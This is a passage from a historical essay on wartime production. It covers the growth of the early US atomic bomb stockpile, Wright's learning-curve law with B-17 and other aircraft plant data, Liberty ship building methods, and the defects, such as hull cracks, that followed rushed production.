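The first improvements came from fixing ordinary problems. The Commission authorised another shift at Dayton and planned to make scarce parts at Los Alamos as an emergency measure, even if this delayed research. On 25 April 1947 technicians assembled the first new castings from Inyokern. The Commission also told General Electric, which ran Hanford, to concentrate on two new reactors and on recovering uranium from used fuel. To make room for that work, it cut the budget for the company's proposed laboratory from $36 million to $20 million.

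In April and May 1948 the Commission tested three new bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in the Sandstone series. Compared with the 1945 test bomb, one released nearly twice as much energy and another 50% more, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). Norris and colleagues report that one of the improvements raised the explosive power of a given quantity of fissile material by 75%. The tests also confirmed that the main type of bomb could use the growing stock of uranium-235, so producing these bombs depended less on plutonium from Hanford.

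Los Alamos Science (1983) credits the Sandstone tests with ending the laboratory-style layout of the weapons and opening the way to mass-produced components and assembly-line methods. The first mass-produced model was in production from March 1949 to April 1951.

Sandstone explains only part of the rise. If the official figures are mid-year counts, the stock had already grown from 13 to 50 by June 1948, probably too soon after the tests for the new designs to have reached production. Most of that first increase must have come from the restored supply of parts and from earlier work on using uranium more efficiently. Sandstone's effect is clearer in 1949 and 1950, when the Commission built 387 bombs, compared with 56 in the previous four years. About half of the 1950 output only replaced older bombs, but the new ones were more powerful. According to the official totals, the average bomb's explosive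 power rose from the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT in 1947 to about 32,000 tons in 1950.

The Commission also ordered new plants, but most came too late to affect the stockpile in 1950. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the Commission decided to add a third plant of the main type for separating uranium-235 at Oak Ridge. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs asked for far more bombs than the existing plants could make, which required a fourth plant. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, and after the Korean War began in 1950 the Commission chose sites for two more complexes, in South Carolina and Kentucky. The stockpile reached 841 weapons in 1952 and 18,638 in 1960.

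### How many bombs the planners wanted

Air force planners made the first systematic estimate of how many atomic bombs the country needed in September 1945. Their study, which survives in the National Archives' *Correspondence ("Top Secret") of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*, uses much the same reasoning as the general formula for a decisive quantity. They listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and gave 15 of them priority. Ten would need three bombs each, four would need two each, and one would need a single bomb, for a total of 39. The planners added ten bombs for enemy bases within range of America and ten for places such as the Suez Canal, where bombs could block enemy movements.

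The planners assumed that 75% of the bombs would land close enough to their targets and that the attackers would lose 35% before they could drop them. That left about 48% effective, so the minimum was

(39 + 10 + 10) ÷ 0.48 = 123 bombs

Destroying all 66 cities would take 204 effective bombs instead of 39, which raised the total to 466. The planners called this the optimum and wanted all the bombs available on the first day of a war.

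Groves replied that the numbers were "excessive". He thought each bomb would destroy at least twice the area the planners had assumed, and that a city would stop functioning long before it was completely destroyed. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein repeats the calculation with one effective bomb per city and gets 73 and 179. By 1947, when the official stock was 13 bombs, the military estimated that it would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to Abrahamson.

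The dates below assume that the stock grew evenly between one official count and the next.

| Requirement | Bombs | Date passed, if the counts are for June | Date passed, if they are for December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cities, one effective bomb each | 73 | September 1948 | March 1949 |
| 1945 minimum | 123 | February 1949 | August 1949 |
| 66 cities, one effective bomb each | 179 | July 1949 | January 1950 |
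| 1947 estimate | 400 | March 1951 | September 1951 |
| 1945 optimum | 466 | July 1951 | January 1952 |

The United States therefore took about three and a half to four years after the July 1945 test to reach the 1945 minimum, and six or more to reach the optimum. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949. By then the United States had held the minimum for about seven months at most, and perhaps for only a few weeks. The Soviet Union still had to build its own stockpile, so the American lead in numbers outlasted the monopoly.

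Besides the 123 bombs, the air force needed overseas bases with assembly teams to carry out the plan, because its B-29 bombers could not fly from the continental United States to Soviet targets and back. It also needed access to the bombs, which the Commission kept. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the whole stockpile. Truman decided against it two days later.

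The planners' figures were uncertain. The 1945 minimum assumed that attackers would lose 35% of their bombs on the way. If they had lost half, the minimum would have been about 157 bombs. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) argues that the numbers of bombs and missiles the military later sought were arbitrary, whether large or small. In 1956 and 1957 one army general told Congress that his service alone required 151,000 nuclear weapons.

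## Learning curves and Wright's law

The army officers who assembled atomic bombs at Sandia cut the job from days to hours as they practised and reorganised it. Aircraft factories had shown the same pattern for years, and military buyers were already planning purchases around it by the mid-1920s, according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. In 1936 Theodore Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, gave it a formula. He plotted the cost of each aircraft against its number in the production sequence, and on logarithmic scales the graphs looked like straight lines. A straight line on such a graph means that cost falls by the same percentage every time the number built doubles. This is now called Wright's law:

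C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. The cost can be in money or, as in most of the aircraft data, in hours of labour. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is the progress ratio. A common assumption for aircraft is 80%, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 20,000 hours, the second takes 16,000 and the 150th takes

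20,000 × 150^(−0.32) ≈ 3,986 hours

(with b unrounded). Most of the saving comes early, because cumulative output doubles more than seven times over the first 150 aircraft and only once over the next 150.

Wright's own version, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, applied the rule to the average cost of all the aircraft built so far. In that version, 3,986 hours is the average for the first 150 aircraft, and the 150th takes only about 2,700. Anyone who borrows a progress ratio needs to know which version it came from. Below, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit.

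Wright had little data. One of his series had fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40, as Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright thought that costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes disrupted them less, and the time spent setting up machines was spread over more aircraft. Better tooling and standard procedures also let less skilled people do the work. Only the workers' growing proficiency is learning in the ordinary sense, and Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

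Forecasts from the formula are sensitive to the progress ratio. If the first unit takes 20,000 hours, the 1,000th takes about 1,140 hours at a ratio of 75%, 2,160 at 80% and 3,960 at 85%. The economist Armen Alchian studied 22 wartime airframe factories and found that the curve did not predict their labour hours reliably.

### What learning alone does to a ramp-up

Suppose a factory has a fixed workforce that supplies H hours a month. After t months it has worked Ht hours. The hours needed for the first n units add up to roughly C(1) × n^(1−b) ÷ (1 − b). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

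n = [(1 − b) × Ht ÷ C(1)]^(1/(1−b))

On an 80% learning curve, total output grows as about t^1.47 and the monthly rate as about t^0.47, so doubling the elapsed time raises the monthly rate by only about 39%. The table shows a factory with 100,000 labor hours a month, or about 600 workers, whose first unit takes 20,000 hours.

| End of month | Hours for the latest unit | Units a month | Units made so far |
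|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,490 | 15 | 33 |
| 6 | 4,720 | 21 | 88 |
| 12 | 3,420 | 29 | 241 |
| 24 | 2,470 | 41 | 664 |
| 36 | 2,040 | 49 | 1,203 |

Between months 6 and 12, this factory's rate rises by 38%. On the average curve for British jet engines, the rate tripled over the same months. An 80% learning curve alone can't produce a ramp-up that steep, so the engine makers must also have been adding workers and machines.

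Learning reduces how many workers a growing factory has to add. If total output and the monthly rate both double, each unit takes 20% less labour, so the factory needs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as many labour hours. The American aircraft industry's output, measured by weight, rose 45-fold from 1940 to 1944. *The Production Record* estimates that floor space rose perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold. On those figures, output per worker nearly tripled, but the larger workforce contributed much more to the growth.

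On a steeper learning curve, with a progress ratio of 72%, doubling the elapsed time raises a fixed workforce's production rate by about 86%.

Learning also saves much more labour than material. The government cut the price it paid Boeing for a B-17 bomber by 40% over the war, from $242,200 to $144,824, while the labour in each one fell by well over 80%. The later aircraft also carried more equipment. If the supply of aluminium or radio tubes limits production, faster assembly does little to bring the decisive quantity closer.

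### Man-hours in the aircraft plants

*The Production Record* gives the labour in one complete airframe at seven plants, including subcontracted work and the installation of engines and equipment.

| Aircraft | Plant | January 1943 | January 1944 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 heavy bomber | Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
| B-24 heavy bomber | Consolidated, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
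| B-25 medium bomber | North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |
| C-46 transport | Curtiss, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% |
| C-54 transport | Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% |
| P-38 fighter | Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | 35% |
| P-47 fighter | Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |

The San Diego plant had delivered about 1,300 B-24s by the start of 1943 and 3,640 a year later, or about one and a half doublings. A 42% fall over that many doublings implies a progress ratio of about 70%. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it is close to what Mishina found for the B-17.

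### What Boeing learned, and who learned it

Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built almost all of the company's B-17s, using a report that the Army Air Forces compiled just after the war. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. Over the whole period, labour per aircraft fell by 27.9% with each doubling of output, a progress ratio of 72%.

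The early part of the ramp-up depended on more people and equipment. Boeing increased its direct workforce from 9,972 in August 1941 to 21,083 six months later, and by May 1942 most of its machinery and tooling was in place. After that the direct workforce fluctuated around 17,000. Boeing had equipped the plant for 75 bombers a month, but output passed 100 in July 1942 and 200 in May 1943, and peaked at 362 in March 1944. Small feeder plants added about 10% to the floor space and subcontractors' share of the work rose from 28% to about 33%, neither of which comes close to explaining the increase.

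The bomber hadn't become easier to build. Boeing made more than 1,500 engineering changes to the mass-produced version, mostly because combat crews had found weaknesses, and many of the changes added guns or other armament. The individual workers had not become more skilled either. Many of the craftsmen who built the early B-17s had enlisted or become supervisors, and Boeing had to lower its hiring standards to replace them. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so most of its workforce had been in factory jobs for only a year or two when the plant set its records.

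Work moved through the plant faster. A B-17 spent an average of 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942, 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. The number of aircraft on the floor equals the monthly rate times the months each one spends there, so a plant with room for 148 unfinished aircraft can deliver 100 a month if each takes 1.48 months and 308 a month if each takes 0.48.

Boeing's managers achieved this partly by dividing the bomber into more subassemblies, so more people could work on it without getting in each other's way. They also reduced rework. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour, and much of that went on correcting parts that didn't fit. In one case, a machine broke down and a worker finished the parts with a hand tool to stay on schedule, which caused fitting problems further down the line. Better templates, illustrations and procedures made such errors less common.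 Parts also had to arrive at the right moment, since a crane could not move a fuselage section until the next work area had a free jig. Executives at other bomber plants found that handling took more than 70% of the time parts spent in the factory, and that some parts travelled over a mile between stations fifty feet apart.

Mishina concludes that the people who learned were mainly the managers who coordinated production. The production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though the later figure includes people working on the B-29. The purchasing staff who tracked outside parts and advised suppliers grew from six to 130.

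Mishina then compared three measures of the plant's experience: the time since production began, the total number of bombers built, and the highest monthly rate reached so far. All three rise together during a ramp-up, so their effects are hard to separate until output falls. When Boeing cut production in 1944, the labour per aircraft rose from 15,316 hours in August to 21,357 in December, even though the total built was still growing. All three measures fitted the data closely, but estimates based on time or total output were consistently too low whenever the labour per aircraft stopped falling. Mishina preferred the highest monthly rate because its errors showed no such pattern. He thought the plant learned by trying to produce more than it ever had, and learned little by repeating what it could already do.

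The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from one plant. Boeing was converting the building to B-29 work during the same months, and the disruption could have hidden further learning. In a comment printed with Mishina's paper, the economist Ross Thomson asks whether the learning came before the output records, since managers who have learned something can then set a new record. He also notes that productivity kept improving for a while after output had peaked. He thinks new equipment and knowledge from other firms explain much of the improvement before mid-1942, when labour productivity grew by 14% a month, compared with 4% afterwards.

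### Whether making more units causes costs to fall

If experience lowers costs, a government can make a weapon cheaper by ordering more. But the same pattern would appear if falling costs led buyers to order more. General progress in technology could also lower costs while output happened to be rising. In most industries, total output grows so steadily that researchers can barely separate the effect of experience from that of time using statistics.

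*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data from the Second World War to address these problems. The armed forces ordered weapons mostly because they needed them, not because the weapons had become cheap, and production rose, levelled off and then fell. The paper draws on 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten broad categories. It estimates the effect of experience with each product alongside a time trend common to all products, and finds that the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

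Suppose the labour needed to make a product halves over a year. If experience and time contributed equally, each alone would have cut it by about 29%, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A factory that rushes to build more units in that year gains more experience but no more time. Wright's law would therefore overstate the gain from rushing, because the usual curve attributes both reductions to experience.

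The split is an average, and some products responded to experience much more than others. It also doesn't show what the experience consisted of, because research on a product may grow along with its output. Lafond and colleagues disagree with Mishina about cutbacks, reporting that the B-17 pattern, in which productivity stopped growing after a cutback, does not hold across their data. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car dropped sharply after peaking at 400 a month in September 1943, but the labour per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously.

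Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, worries about a different kind of reverse causation. Military buyers tended to give orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, so a plant with rising productivity would receive more orders, and the orders would appear to have caused the rise. He shows clear signs of this in traditional learning-curve estimates, where productivity was already rising before the extra orders arrived.

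To get round the problem, he used monthly records from 61 plants making 83 aircraft models. For each production line, he estimated demand from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters. Demand for each type depended on the course of the war and had little to do with any one plant's efficiency. He found that when demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1%, its productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, rose by about a third of 1%. The plant therefore needed only about two-thirds of 1% more labour and capital to meet the extra demand. When output grows steadily, an 80% curve implies almost the same increase in labour for each 1% increase in output.

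Over the following year, the productivity gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been working close to capacity at the start of the war. His measures of how stretched a plant was included its number of shifts, its workers' weekly hours and the local shortage of labour. The stretched plants were more likely to adopt production-line methods when demand rose. They also moved about 10% of their production hours to feeder plants within six months and controlled absenteeism better. This supports Mishina's view that factories learn when they have to stretch, with evidence from far more than one plant. It also suggests that a new factory with spare capacity may learn more slowly than a stretched one.

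Field judges the war's effect on productivity much less favourably in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. He found that output relative to labour and capital across manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11% in all, and by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. He blames the sudden change in what factories made, how firms behaved amid shortages, and the loss of resources to Japanese and German action.

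These results are compatible with the falling man-hours in the bomber plants. A carmaker that switches to aircraft engines gives up a product it has made for decades and starts at the top of a new learning curve. Productivity can rise quickly at every plant making a new weapon and still be lower than it was for the old product. Firms that waited for materials, or hoarded them, would also have lowered the average. But the size of the national decline is uncertain. Thomson cites other estimates in which labour productivity in the whole economy grew by about 7% a year from 1941 to 1944. Those estimates cover more than manufacturing, and they may also value weapons that never had a market price differently.

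### How much a second factory has to relearn

A second factory starting to make a product can receive drawings, tools and advice from the first, but its workers and managers still have to practise. Johnstone measured how much of the lead plant's progress the other wartime bomber plants lost. In his worked example, the lead plant has followed the 80% curve from 20,000 hours for its first aircraft to 3,986 for its 150th, saving about 16,000 hours. If the second factory loses 20% of that saving, its first aircraft takes 7,188 hours, about the same as the lead plant's 24th.

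With a 20% loss, the second factory still has to build another 126 aircraft to match the lead plant's 3,986 hours per aircraft. By the formula, that takes about 630,000 hours of labour, nearly three-quarters of the 860,000 or so that the lead plant needed to reach the same point.

| Plant | Bomber | Learning lost | Eventually needed less labour than the lead plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega, Burbank | B-17 | 2% | Yes |
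| Consolidated, Fort Worth | B-24 | 3% | No |
| Douglas, Long Beach | B-17 | 12% | Yes |
| Boeing, Renton | B-29 | 14% | No |
| Martin, Omaha | B-29 | 36% | No |
| Douglas, Tulsa | B-24 | 47% | No |
| Bell, Marietta | B-29 | 49% | No |
| North American, Dallas | B-24 | 54% | No |
| Ford, Willow Run | B-24 | 106% | Yes |

The average loss was 36%. On the 80% curve in the example, a second factory's first aircraft would take about as much labour as the lead plant's ninth. Willow Run lost more than 100% because its first bombers took more labour per pound than San Diego's first.

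The plants that lost least had close contact with the people who already knew the work. In May 1941, Boeing, Douglas and Vega set up a joint committee that coordinated drawings, schedules, purchasing and inspection for the B-17. If Douglas or Vega simplified a part, the committee recommended the new design to all three. Renton, like Fort Worth, started with managers and engineers from its company's existing plants. The B-24 plants had no such committee. The B-29 programme had one, but the design was experimental and changed constantly, two of the original partners dropped out, and five other companies supplied major sections.

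Eight of the nine second plants eventually matched the hours the lead plant had needed at the same point in its own production, usually because they improved slightly faster. They may have avoided some of the late drawings and tooling errors that slowed the lead plant early on. They also built at least 500 aircraft each, and Johnstone thinks catching up would probably have been impossible in a run of 50 or 100. He found an average loss of 37% in six more recent cases involving aircraft components, even though the lead plants had worked hard to pass on what they knew.

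A second factory can still shorten the production gap when the decisive quantity is large. Suppose a country needs 1,000 aircraft and can build them all in one factory or split them equally between two of the same size. If the two factories share no learning, an 80% curve makes their total labour about 25% higher than that of one factory, but they work in parallel and finish in about 62% of the time. If they shared all their learning, they would finish in half the time.

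Opening more factories also spread experienced managers more thinly. At the end of 1938 the five leading American airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each, and five years later they had more than 100,000. *The Production Record* cites a study that ranked the time needed to find managers and turn them into working teams among the main limits on the speed of the expansion.

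## Liberty ships and where their speed came from

Wartime factories that copied another company's bomber had to relearn part of the work. American shipyards had to do the same on a larger scale to build the Liberty ship, a cargo ship adapted from a British design. Eighteen yards, many of them new, delivered 2,710 Liberty ships between December 1941 and the end of the war.

### An old-fashioned ship

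British yards had few orders during the depression of the 1930s, and some used the time to develop cargo ships that burned less coal. The *Dorington Court*, built in Sunderland, became the basis for a wartime standard ship meant to carry about 10,000 tons at 11 knots. Its triple-expansion steam engine was a type of piston engine that cargo ships had used since the 1880s.

In the autumn of 1940 a British mission went to North America to order copies (Bourneuf, 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*). That December it contracted for 60 ships from two new yards, in Maine and California. Admiral Emory Land, chairman of the US Maritime Commission, which ran merchant shipbuilding, did not want such ships for his own country. He preferred the Commission's faster designs, which would be useful for 20 years. But those designs needed turbines, as did the navy, and the country could not make enough for both.

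| | British type | Commission's standard types |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 knots | 15 to 16 knots |
| Cost per ship | $1.4–1.6 million | $2.25–2.5 million |
| Time to first ship | 11 months | 15 months |
| Output after that | 100 a year from 27 slipways | 50 a year from 25 slipways |

Roosevelt announced a programme of 200 simple ships on 3 January 1941. Within days the Commission's staff had sketched an American hull with fewer curved plates, and most of the shipbuilders they consulted thought it would be easier to build. The Commission's vice-chairman, Howard Vickery, still chose the British design. He reckoned its extra curves would add only a little labour. Nobody knew how the American hull would behave at sea, and the naval architects Gibbs & Cox were already redrawing the British plans.

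The plans had to be redrawn for much the same reason as those of the B-24. British yards made only about 30% as many drawings as American ones, because their workers worked out more details on the job. The engine's 80 drawings became about 550. The Ohio company that made engines for the British order had built very few marine engines since 1922, but it delivered the first one six months after signing its contract. For their own ships, the Americans switched from coal to oil and chose a boiler with straight, interchangeable tubes. The American Bureau of Shipping, which approved the plans, recommended cutting the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27.

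The exact design was untried when the British signed the contracts. Bourneuf dates the California yard's first launch to 16 August 1941, a week before Sunderland launched the first British ship from the same plans. But the hull differed only modestly from those of ships already in service, and the engine was well known.

### Deliveries and building times

The Commission signed the first Liberty contract on 14 March 1941. A Baltimore yard laid the first keel on 30 April, and the first ship was ready on 30 December, almost a year after Roosevelt's announcement.

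| Year | Ships delivered | Average days from keel to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | 236 |
| 1942 | 542 | 96 |
| 1943 | 1,295 | 51 |
| 1944 | 727 | 54 |
| 1945 | 144 | 64 |

The delivery figures come from Bourneuf. The yearly averages are weighted averages of his monthly figures, which leave out tankers and colliers. The slight rise in 1944 probably reflects a change in the mix of yards building Liberty ships, since two of the largest had mostly moved on to other types.

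Published totals differ partly because writers count different versions. The 2,710 ships included 2,580 of the basic cargo type and 130 colliers, tankers and military transports. The naval history website Naval Gazing gives 2,708 without explaining the difference. Writers also differ on the number of yards. Some give 16, presumably because two companies each ran a pair of neighbouring yards.

Ships became decisive once the Allies could build them faster than the enemy sank them. Naval Gazing dates this to December 1942, 23 months after Roosevelt's announcement. By the end of that month the yards had delivered 544 Liberty ships. Other new ships and better defences against submarines also helped the Allies reach this point.

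### Moving work off the slipway

A traditional yard riveted most of a ship's steel plates together on the slipway, the sloping berth from which the finished hull slides into the water. The slipway was usually the bottleneck, because only a limited number of people could work on the hull at once and the yard could not start the next ship there until it had launched that hull.

Steel entered a Liberty yard on the inland side. Workers cut and shaped it in shops, welded the pieces into small sections, and joined these into larger ones that often weighed up to 45 tons. Cranes lifted the large sections onto the hull. According to Naval Gazing, workers had assembled about 80% of a ship's steel before they laid its keel. After the launch, the ship moved to a nearby dock for wiring, painting and rigging. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) reports that workers typically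 laid the next keel on the empty slipway within 24 hours.

Planners at first considered having bridge builders and other steel firms make many of the sections, partly because shipyard machine tools were scarce. But transport would have limited the size of the sections, and the yards made them on site instead.

Welding suited this method because a crew in a shop could turn a section to the easiest angle for welding or use an automatic machine. It was also easier to teach than riveting, which mattered because most recruits had never built a ship. It did not save labour at first. The British mission estimated that a riveted ship took 336,000 hours of direct labour in Britain, while the first welded ones in North America took about 600,000. The California yard eventually cut this to 375,000. Most yards still used some rivets. Some of the welded hulls later cracked.

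Building one design also let the yards split the trades into separate tasks, so each worker learned a few and repeated them. One shop or group of shops made all of a yard's copies of a given part. Suppliers could buy special tooling that paid off only over hundreds of units. One company drew the hull's curves at full size and sent the measurements to the other yards. When a completed ship needed a change, such as different doors, the yard often sent it to a repair yard instead of holding up the line. The Army's modification centres did the same job for bombers.

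### How a shorter stay multiplies output

The number of ships a yard can launch in a year is

slipways × 365 ÷ (days on the slipway + days between ships)

Suppose a yard has 12 slipways and each needs one day between ships. If each hull occupies a slipway for 120 days, the yard launches 12 × 365 ÷ 121, or about 36 ships a year. If that time falls by 80% to 24 days, the yard launches about 175. Naval Gazing gives 80% as the average fall between a yard's first batch of ships and its tenth. The higher output is realistic, because one of the Richmond yards in California had 12 slipways and delivered 187 ships in 1943.

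Boeing got more bombers from its existing floor space the same way. But the yard's shops would have to supply the slipways with nearly five times as many sections. Even if each ship took half the labour, the yard would need about 2.4 times as many workers, as well as more cranes, welding machines and steel.

More yards also opened. In Bourneuf's monthly figures for cargo ships and transports, five yards delivered 16 ships in March 1942 and fifteen yards delivered 120 in May 1943. Each yard was then delivering two and a half times as many ships on average. May 1943 was the programme's best month for these ships, 17 months after the first delivery. Aircraft factories took about as long to reach their peak.

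Official building times left out the initial fabrication because the count began when workers laid the keel. Naval Gazing estimates that an average ship in 1943 took 85 days: 35 for fabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 for fitting out. Moving work from the slipway into the shops would have shortened the official time even if the whole job took just as long.

### The *Robert E. Peary*

The best-known Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, benefited from that way of counting. Workers at Richmond laid its keel on 8 November 1942 and launched it 4 days and 15½ hours later. It left for sea trials after another three days.

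By Bourneuf's figures, the builders had done 152,000 of about 210,000 feet of welding before they laid the keel. They had also combined roughly 250,000 parts into 97 sections, so the cranes had to lift only one section every 69 minutes on average. The midship deckhouse arrived with its clocks and signal flags in place.

Thompson calls the *Peary* a publicity stunt. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days, and ships completed that November averaged 56 days. The *Peary* shows how little work had to be done on the slipway, but no yard could have kept up that pace, because each ship would still have needed weeks of work in the shops.

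### Whether experience made the yards faster

Labour per ship also fell, which a change in the starting point for measuring construction time can't explain. Thompson gives these figures for the four largest yards, in thousands of hours.

| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Shipbuilding (Calship), Los Angeles | 1,735 | 475 | 406 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 |
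| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199 | 465 | 412 |
| Oregon Shipbuilding, Portland | 1,058 | 530 | 294 |

Early researchers attributed the yards' growing speed to experience. In 1945 Allen Searle found that labour per ship fell by 12% to 24% each time a yard's total output doubled. Leonard Rapping reached a similar conclusion in 1965 from the records of fifteen yards, after allowing for labour and equipment. The economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty records "the best evidence I know of" on how productivity improves on the job.

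Rapping had no direct figures for equipment, so he used the number of slipways instead, which hardly changed once a yard was open. Thompson found the Commission's authorisations for Calship in the National Archives. The original 14 slipways and their supporting facilities accounted for only about a third of the total investment. In January 1942 the Commission approved $2.8 million for a larger prefabrication plant and better welding equipment. In June it added $1.9 million, largely for cranes that could lift bigger sections. Rapping's method would have left out almost all of this later investment.

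At Calship, investment and total output rose together so closely that either could serve as a statistical proxy for the other. Earlier studies might therefore have mistaken the effect of new cranes for the effect of practice. A comparison between yards also suggests that equipment mattered. Four yards with above-average productivity had about 41 tons of crane capacity per slipway, while three below average had 27.

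The improvement also looked larger because workers began the first ships before the yards were finished. In January 1942 one yard in Maine was building four ships with three of its seven planned cranes in operation, and its workers were welding two of those ships largely by hand. Labour hours would have fallen once the other cranes arrived, even if nobody had learned anything.

Thompson concluded in a 1997 working paper that these causes, together with changes in quality and in how fully the yard used its capacity, explained "virtually all" of Calship's gain. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. He attributed the whole 45% fall in labour over the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, although learning curves are steepest at the start. To correct for errors in his equipment figures, he used the number of ships already built to predict how much equipment the yard had. This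 correction is valid only if experience had no effect of its own, which was the point in dispute.

Investment is also hard to separate from learning. Vickery told Congress that yards often asked for more money because of "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", which suggests that experience showed managers what to buy. Thompson replies that the main expansions followed new orders, such as those after Pearl Harbor. Both could be true, since managers could receive money because of new orders and use their experience to decide how to spend it.

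In the 2001 article from this research, Thompson reported only that estimates of learning were sensitive to the new data on capital, which is a weaker claim than that learning contributed almost nothing. The early studies probably overestimated the effect of experience, but the Liberty records aren't enough to determine how large it was.

### How quickly the yards forgot

If a yard's skill fades when work stops, a government can't pause production and resume where it left off. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the Liberty yards lost knowledge quickly. An online essay, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their estimate as 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's later estimate as 3% to 6%. After a year, a yard would keep 3% to 14% of its knowledge at the higher rates and about 50% to 70% at the lower ones.

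Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) goes further than the essay suggests. He used archive records, allowed for changes in the types of ship each yard built, and found that forgetting was much smaller than earlier studies had reported and "may well be zero". But these yards were mostly busy throughout the war, so their records are weak evidence about what happens when a yard closes for years and its workers leave.

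### Copying a ship and inventing a device

The Liberty programme is good evidence of how fast a rich country can mass-produce something it already understands. The Commission avoided most of the uncertainty of a new device. It turned down an easier hull because nobody had tried it, and chose an engine that firms outside the navy's programme could make. It also accepted a slow ship, which officials described to Congress as a "five-year" vessel. Even so, the first delivery came almost a year after the announcement.

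The makers of a new device may need a similar period after their prototype works, in addition to the time spent inventing it. They may need longer if the device depends on a component that nobody has made in quantity, as the proximity fuze did with its tubes. The Liberty yards' methods would be most useful for a large product with a settled design, when one stage of assembly delays the rest. These methods would have done little for the atomic stockpile in 1947, when the United States was short of plutonium and explosive castings.

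## Defects caused by rushed production

The original Liberty design had no sealing ring in the propeller hub because someone had assumed that the shaft, its liner and the propeller would fit together well. According to Bourneuf, mass production did not achieve that fit, and the ring was added only after several shafts had failed. A yard that built one ship at a time might have avoided the problem.

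When production is rushed, shorter tests miss flaws that appear only after months of use or in unusual conditions. New workers make mistakes that experienced ones would notice, and shortages force factories to use substitute materials untried in that product. Inspectors may be reluctant to reject faulty units because each rejection counts against the month's target. A mistake in a drawing, die or steel specification is repeated in every unit until somebody finds it.

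### How many units carry the flaw

At a steady rate of output, the number of flawed units is

flawed units = units per month × months until the factory corrects the flaw

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month. If a flaw takes four months to show in service, one month to trace and one month to correct on the production line, 600 units will have it. The delay matters even more while output is rising. For the factory in the earlier table, a fault in the original design affects 85 units if corrected after six months, but 421 if corrected after a year.

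The damage then depends on whether the units can be repaired. If each repair takes a tenth of the work of building a new unit, repairing all 421 takes as much work as building 42 new ones, or about 13 days' output at the factory's full rate of 100 a month. Replacing them takes more than four months' output. Mechanics must also be able to reach both the units and the fault, which is easier for an engine on an airfield than for a fuze sealed inside a shell.

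### Cracks in the Liberty ships

A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but welding joins the plates into one continuous sheet of steel, so a crack can run across the ship. On 16 January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* split almost in half at its dock in Oregon, in still weather. TWI, a British welding institute, traces the crack to a defective weld at a point where the design concentrated the stress. In March a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York. The US Coast Guard asked for an official inquiry, and a Board of Investigation started work in April.

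One of the Board's earlier reports, which Bourneuf summarises, found fractures, mostly minor, in 432 of 2,993 ships, most of which were Liberties. The final report covered 4,694 wartime merchant ships. About 970 had fractures, and Liberty ships accounted for about 70% of the incidents. According to Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which cites that report, fractures ran completely across the main deck or the bottom of 25 ships, eight ships were lost at sea, and 26 people died. Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) says that 19 Liberty ships split in two, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's figures unless that count includes ships that broke up after the war.

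The Board blamed a combination of causes. Stress builds up at a notch, meaning any sharp corner, crack or gap in a weld. The steel was "notch-sensitive", so in cold weather it could snap at a notch instead of stretching. The ships' square hatch corners had been acceptable in riveted hulls but acted as notches in welded ones. Poor welding added notches, and heavy loads and rough seas put the hulls under stress. Bourneuf also lists stresses locked into the hull by welding in the wrong order. But Sinclair (2008), in *US built merchant ship structural failures*, an online summary of a book by Peter Elphick, says extensive American tests found that locked-in stresses did not start the cracks.

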